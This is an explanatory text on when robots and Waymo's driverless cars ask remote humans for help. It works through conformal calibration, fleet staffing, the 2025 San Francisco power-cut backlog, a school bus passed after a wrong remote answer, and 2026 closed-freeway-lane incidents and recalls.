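*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies conformal prediction to the states in which a policy makes errors. Its guarantee therefore still holds after some changes, such as starting farther from the obstacles, provided the errors happen in much the same places. Retraining can invalidate a threshold even if the surroundings stay the same, because the policy then generates different movements, so Yuan and colleagues recalibrate after each round of training.

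The 85% target is also an average over all cases, so a system can meet it while failing at one kind of case, even when new cases match the calibration cases. In 10 of the 80 calibration cases (12.5%), the policy couldn't place the object as requested. A system could mishandle every such case and still reach 85% overall. Yuan and colleagues therefore measure clear, ambiguous and incapable cases separately.

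"None of the above" does not fill this gap, because it judges predicted outcomes and does not test whether a scene is unfamiliar. For each real task, the world model learned from 350 runs with the same few objects. If someone replaced the cup with a fragile glass, the model might predict that the glass would land in the bin as safely as the cup did. The set would then contain one movement, and the robot would carry it out. A distance test on the camera images could send such a scene to a person before the system considered any options.

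## Waymo's robotaxis: requests for help on public roads

Most experiments with help requests pair one robot with one helper. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has thousands of cars that share a small pool of remote staff. It does not publish the rules that make a car ask for help, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cars use anything like nearest-neighbour distance or classifier confidence. They can only infer from what a car did whether an incident was "unfamiliar" or "ambiguous". But Waymo does describe in its documents what happens after a car asks, and public investigations cover several occasions when something went wrong.

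### Advice from a distance

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares requesting remote help to phoning a friend. The car sends a question, and a remote agent looks at live pictures from its cameras and a 3D view of what it perceives, rewinding the video if necessary. For instance, if the cones at a construction site are arranged oddly, the car might ask which lane they close. The agent can answer the question, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path.

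Waymo gave more detail in a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, who had sent questions to seven companies, including the driverless-truck maker Aurora (2026). According to the letter, the car's software does all the driving, while it waits for an answer and after one arrives, and it can reject the advice. In one of Waymo's videos, the car waits to take a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. The closest thing to remote driving is a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. At the time of the letter, nobody had used the tool outside training.

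The letter describes the trigger only in general terms. A car requests help when it meets an ambiguous situation in which more context might be useful, even if it could confidently proceed. "Ambiguous" has its everyday meaning here and doesn't imply that training examples conflict. Unlike the agent in Confident Execution, a Waymo car may request help purely as a precaution, so even a complete count of requests would not show how often the software was unsure.

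The car keeps reassessing the scene while it waits for a response, and Waymo says the vast majority of requests are resolved before an agent answers. For example, a car might request help getting round a stopped van, and the van might then drive off.

### Seventy people and three thousand cars

The latest staffing figures come from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). As of 17 February 2026, the company had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent on duty. Each week, the cars drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides. About half the agents work in the United States and half in the Philippines. A one-way signal between a car and an agent centre takes about 150 milliseconds if the centre is in the United States and 250 milliseconds if it is abroad. According to Waymo's letter, the average wait for an answer,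 including the agent's thinking time, is "a matter of seconds".

Waymo says requests per mile have fallen but withholds the number as a trade secret. The other six companies also refused to disclose how often their staff help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

The staffing figures give only a loose upper limit on how often agents answer requests. Four million miles a week is about 24,000 miles an hour. If an answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents working nonstop could give 8,400 answers an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles. The true rate could be far lower, and it would exclude requests that the cars resolved themselves.

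### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, affecting 130,000 customers at one point (Bloomberg Government, *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025). Videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains what happened. The company designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes a car first asked a human agent to confirm that its choice was safe. With so many signals out, these requests spiked and formed a backlog. Some cars waited too long for an answer and added to the congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo eventually paused the service, told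 the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

Unfamiliarity may not explain why the cars requested help. A single dark signal was probably familiar, since the cars had a rule for it and Waymo says its approach had worked in smaller outages. The company had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early days, which suggests that engineers wrote a rule requiring them in certain cases, perhaps regardless of the software's confidence. Gridlock and police officers directing traffic may still have made some junctions unfamiliar, ambiguous or both.

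Whatever the trigger was, the power cut put much of the local fleet in the same unusual state at once. Help requests from a fleet are not independent, so a staff large enough for ordinary days can be much too small for a day like this.

Suppose that each of 1,000 cars has a 1% chance of asking for help in any given minute, and that the staff can answer 25 requests a minute. If the cars ask independently, ten requests arrive in an average minute, and more than 25 arrive only about once every six weeks. Now suppose that during a power cut, 300 of the cars reach dark traffic signals in the same minute, and one in five of them asks for help. Those 60 requests, plus seven from the usual 1% of the other 700 cars, make 67, so 42 cars are still waiting at the end of the minute. If the next minute is similar, the queue grows again.

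A request budget like ThriftyDAgger's would not prevent this, because it is based on states the robot has already visited. ThriftyDAgger's robots also sometimes had to wait for a busy supervisor.

Cars waiting for help can also create more work for staff. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, according to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society. This may be difficult if remote assistance treats each car as a separate case. A car that gets no answer also needs a safe way to wait. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody responds, for instance by pulling off the freeway, but a car at a gridlocked junction may have nowhere to go.

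Waymo's main remedy was to update the cars' software with information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". In effect, this adds a missing feature to the state, and one message sent to every car replaces hundreds of separate requests for help. Waymo also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for first responders. Local officials in California can now use geofencing to limit a fleet's access to an area during an emergency, under state rules described in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026).

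Asking for help less often can lead to errors if some of the confirmations were useful. A car that knows only about a power cut could wrongly treat a dark junction as a four-way stop when a police officer is directing traffic there. Nobody has reported that the December update caused such an error, but Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports later trouble at junctions with manual traffic control. A Waymo car followed an officer's directions, and a collision occurred after something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November 2026.

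### A wrong answer about a school bus

A helper can also give a prompt but wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes such a case.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, so the law required traffic to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

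The car stopped and asked a relevant question before doing anything dangerous, which is all that a rule for requesting help can achieve. The failure came afterwards, when the agent answered wrongly and the car accepted the answer. Markey's office argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. It also asks whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. The usual delay of 150 milliseconds seems unlikely to explain the mistake, because the bus still had its stop arms out when the car moved off. The NTSB is still investigating and has not determined a cause.

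One safeguard is to treat the answer as evidence instead of an instruction. Suppose the car is 95% sure that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. The odds that the signals are active start at 19 to 1. An agent is 49 times as likely to say "No" when the signals are inactive as when they are active, so a "No" changes the odds to 19 to 49. That leaves a 28% chance that the signals are active, which is far too high to drive past children. If a second agent independently also said "No", the chance would fall below 1%. Waymo has not published how its cars weigh an answer against their own perception, or how sure this car was.

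Other Waymo cars passed school buses because of a software fault. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, describes the fault. After a software release in August 2025, some cars that had stopped for a bus drove on because the software wrongly determined that they were in the bus's way. Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault and updated all 3,067 affected cars in November 2025. The software made the error by itself, and the report does not mention any questions to remote staff.

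The two failures could look identical to a bystander, since in both a car stops for a bus and then drives past it. A video can establish that the system as a whole failed, but investigators need the records of requests and answers to tell whether the car missed the danger or detected it and received bad advice. The right remedy depends on which happened. Better-trained agents can help only when a car asks, and the car in January did ask, so a more sensitive trigger would not have helped it. The regulator is now examining whether the November 2025 update worked, because most of the reported violations came after it.

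### Cars in closed freeway lanes

During 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that were closed to traffic. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), which Waymo filed, describes the spring incidents. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) covers those of 5 and 6 November, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) adds the last three from the company's latest recall papers.

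| Date in 2026 | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Phoenix | In six incidents, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 5 November | US 101 near Burlingame | Three cars entered an active construction closure |
| 6 November | Highway 280, San Francisco | One car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic |
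| 9 November | Not given | Three more incidents in closed lanes |

After the May incidents, Waymo stopped driving on freeways, updated the software and resumed on 25 June. The update was supposed to make the cars better at recognising construction zones, give those zones more priority over other hazards, and slow a car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a zone. The company still counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, followed by the three on 9 November.

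California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called them an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the department acted despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no car hit anything in the closed lanes. Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets.

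Waymo said the spring incidents happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. For the autumn incidents, it cited only unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed lane and continue along it.

The two stated causes would affect a request for help differently, though this is an inference. If the software did not register the closure, it may have represented the scene as an open road. A distance test based on that representation would then have found nothing unfamiliar, and the policy could also have been confident. This would be the same kind of over-generalisation that led the CoinRun agent to run past its coin. If the software did recognise the closure but ranked another hazard higher, the mistake was in its priorities, and the scene need not have been unfamiliar or ambiguous. The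 recall report does not show whether any of the cars asked for help, so some may have asked and received no useful answer in time.

The incidents also cannot show how good Waymo's detection is overall, because the company has not published how many closures its cars handled correctly. Eight failures would be 0.8% of 1,000 closures but 10% of 80. The incidents do show that the June update was not enough.

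Several cars made the same mistake on the same day. This is less surprising for a fleet than for human drivers, because cars with the same software tend to choose the same action in the same state. Their agreement is therefore no evidence that the action is right. The models in an ensemble, by contrast, are trained differently so that they can disagree. In the power cut, cars in the same state sent too many requests for help, but at a closure they could all make the same error without sending any.

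As with the power cut, information sent to the whole fleet could help. The construction zones in Phoenix were planned, and part of Waymo's June remedy was to identify such zones in advance. This would not help with an unreported closure or a patrol car that starts holding back traffic without warning.

Waymo filed a new recall for the closed-lane problem on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its cars. At the end of the month, its only remedy was still to keep them off freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, who can take over without waiting for the car to request help.
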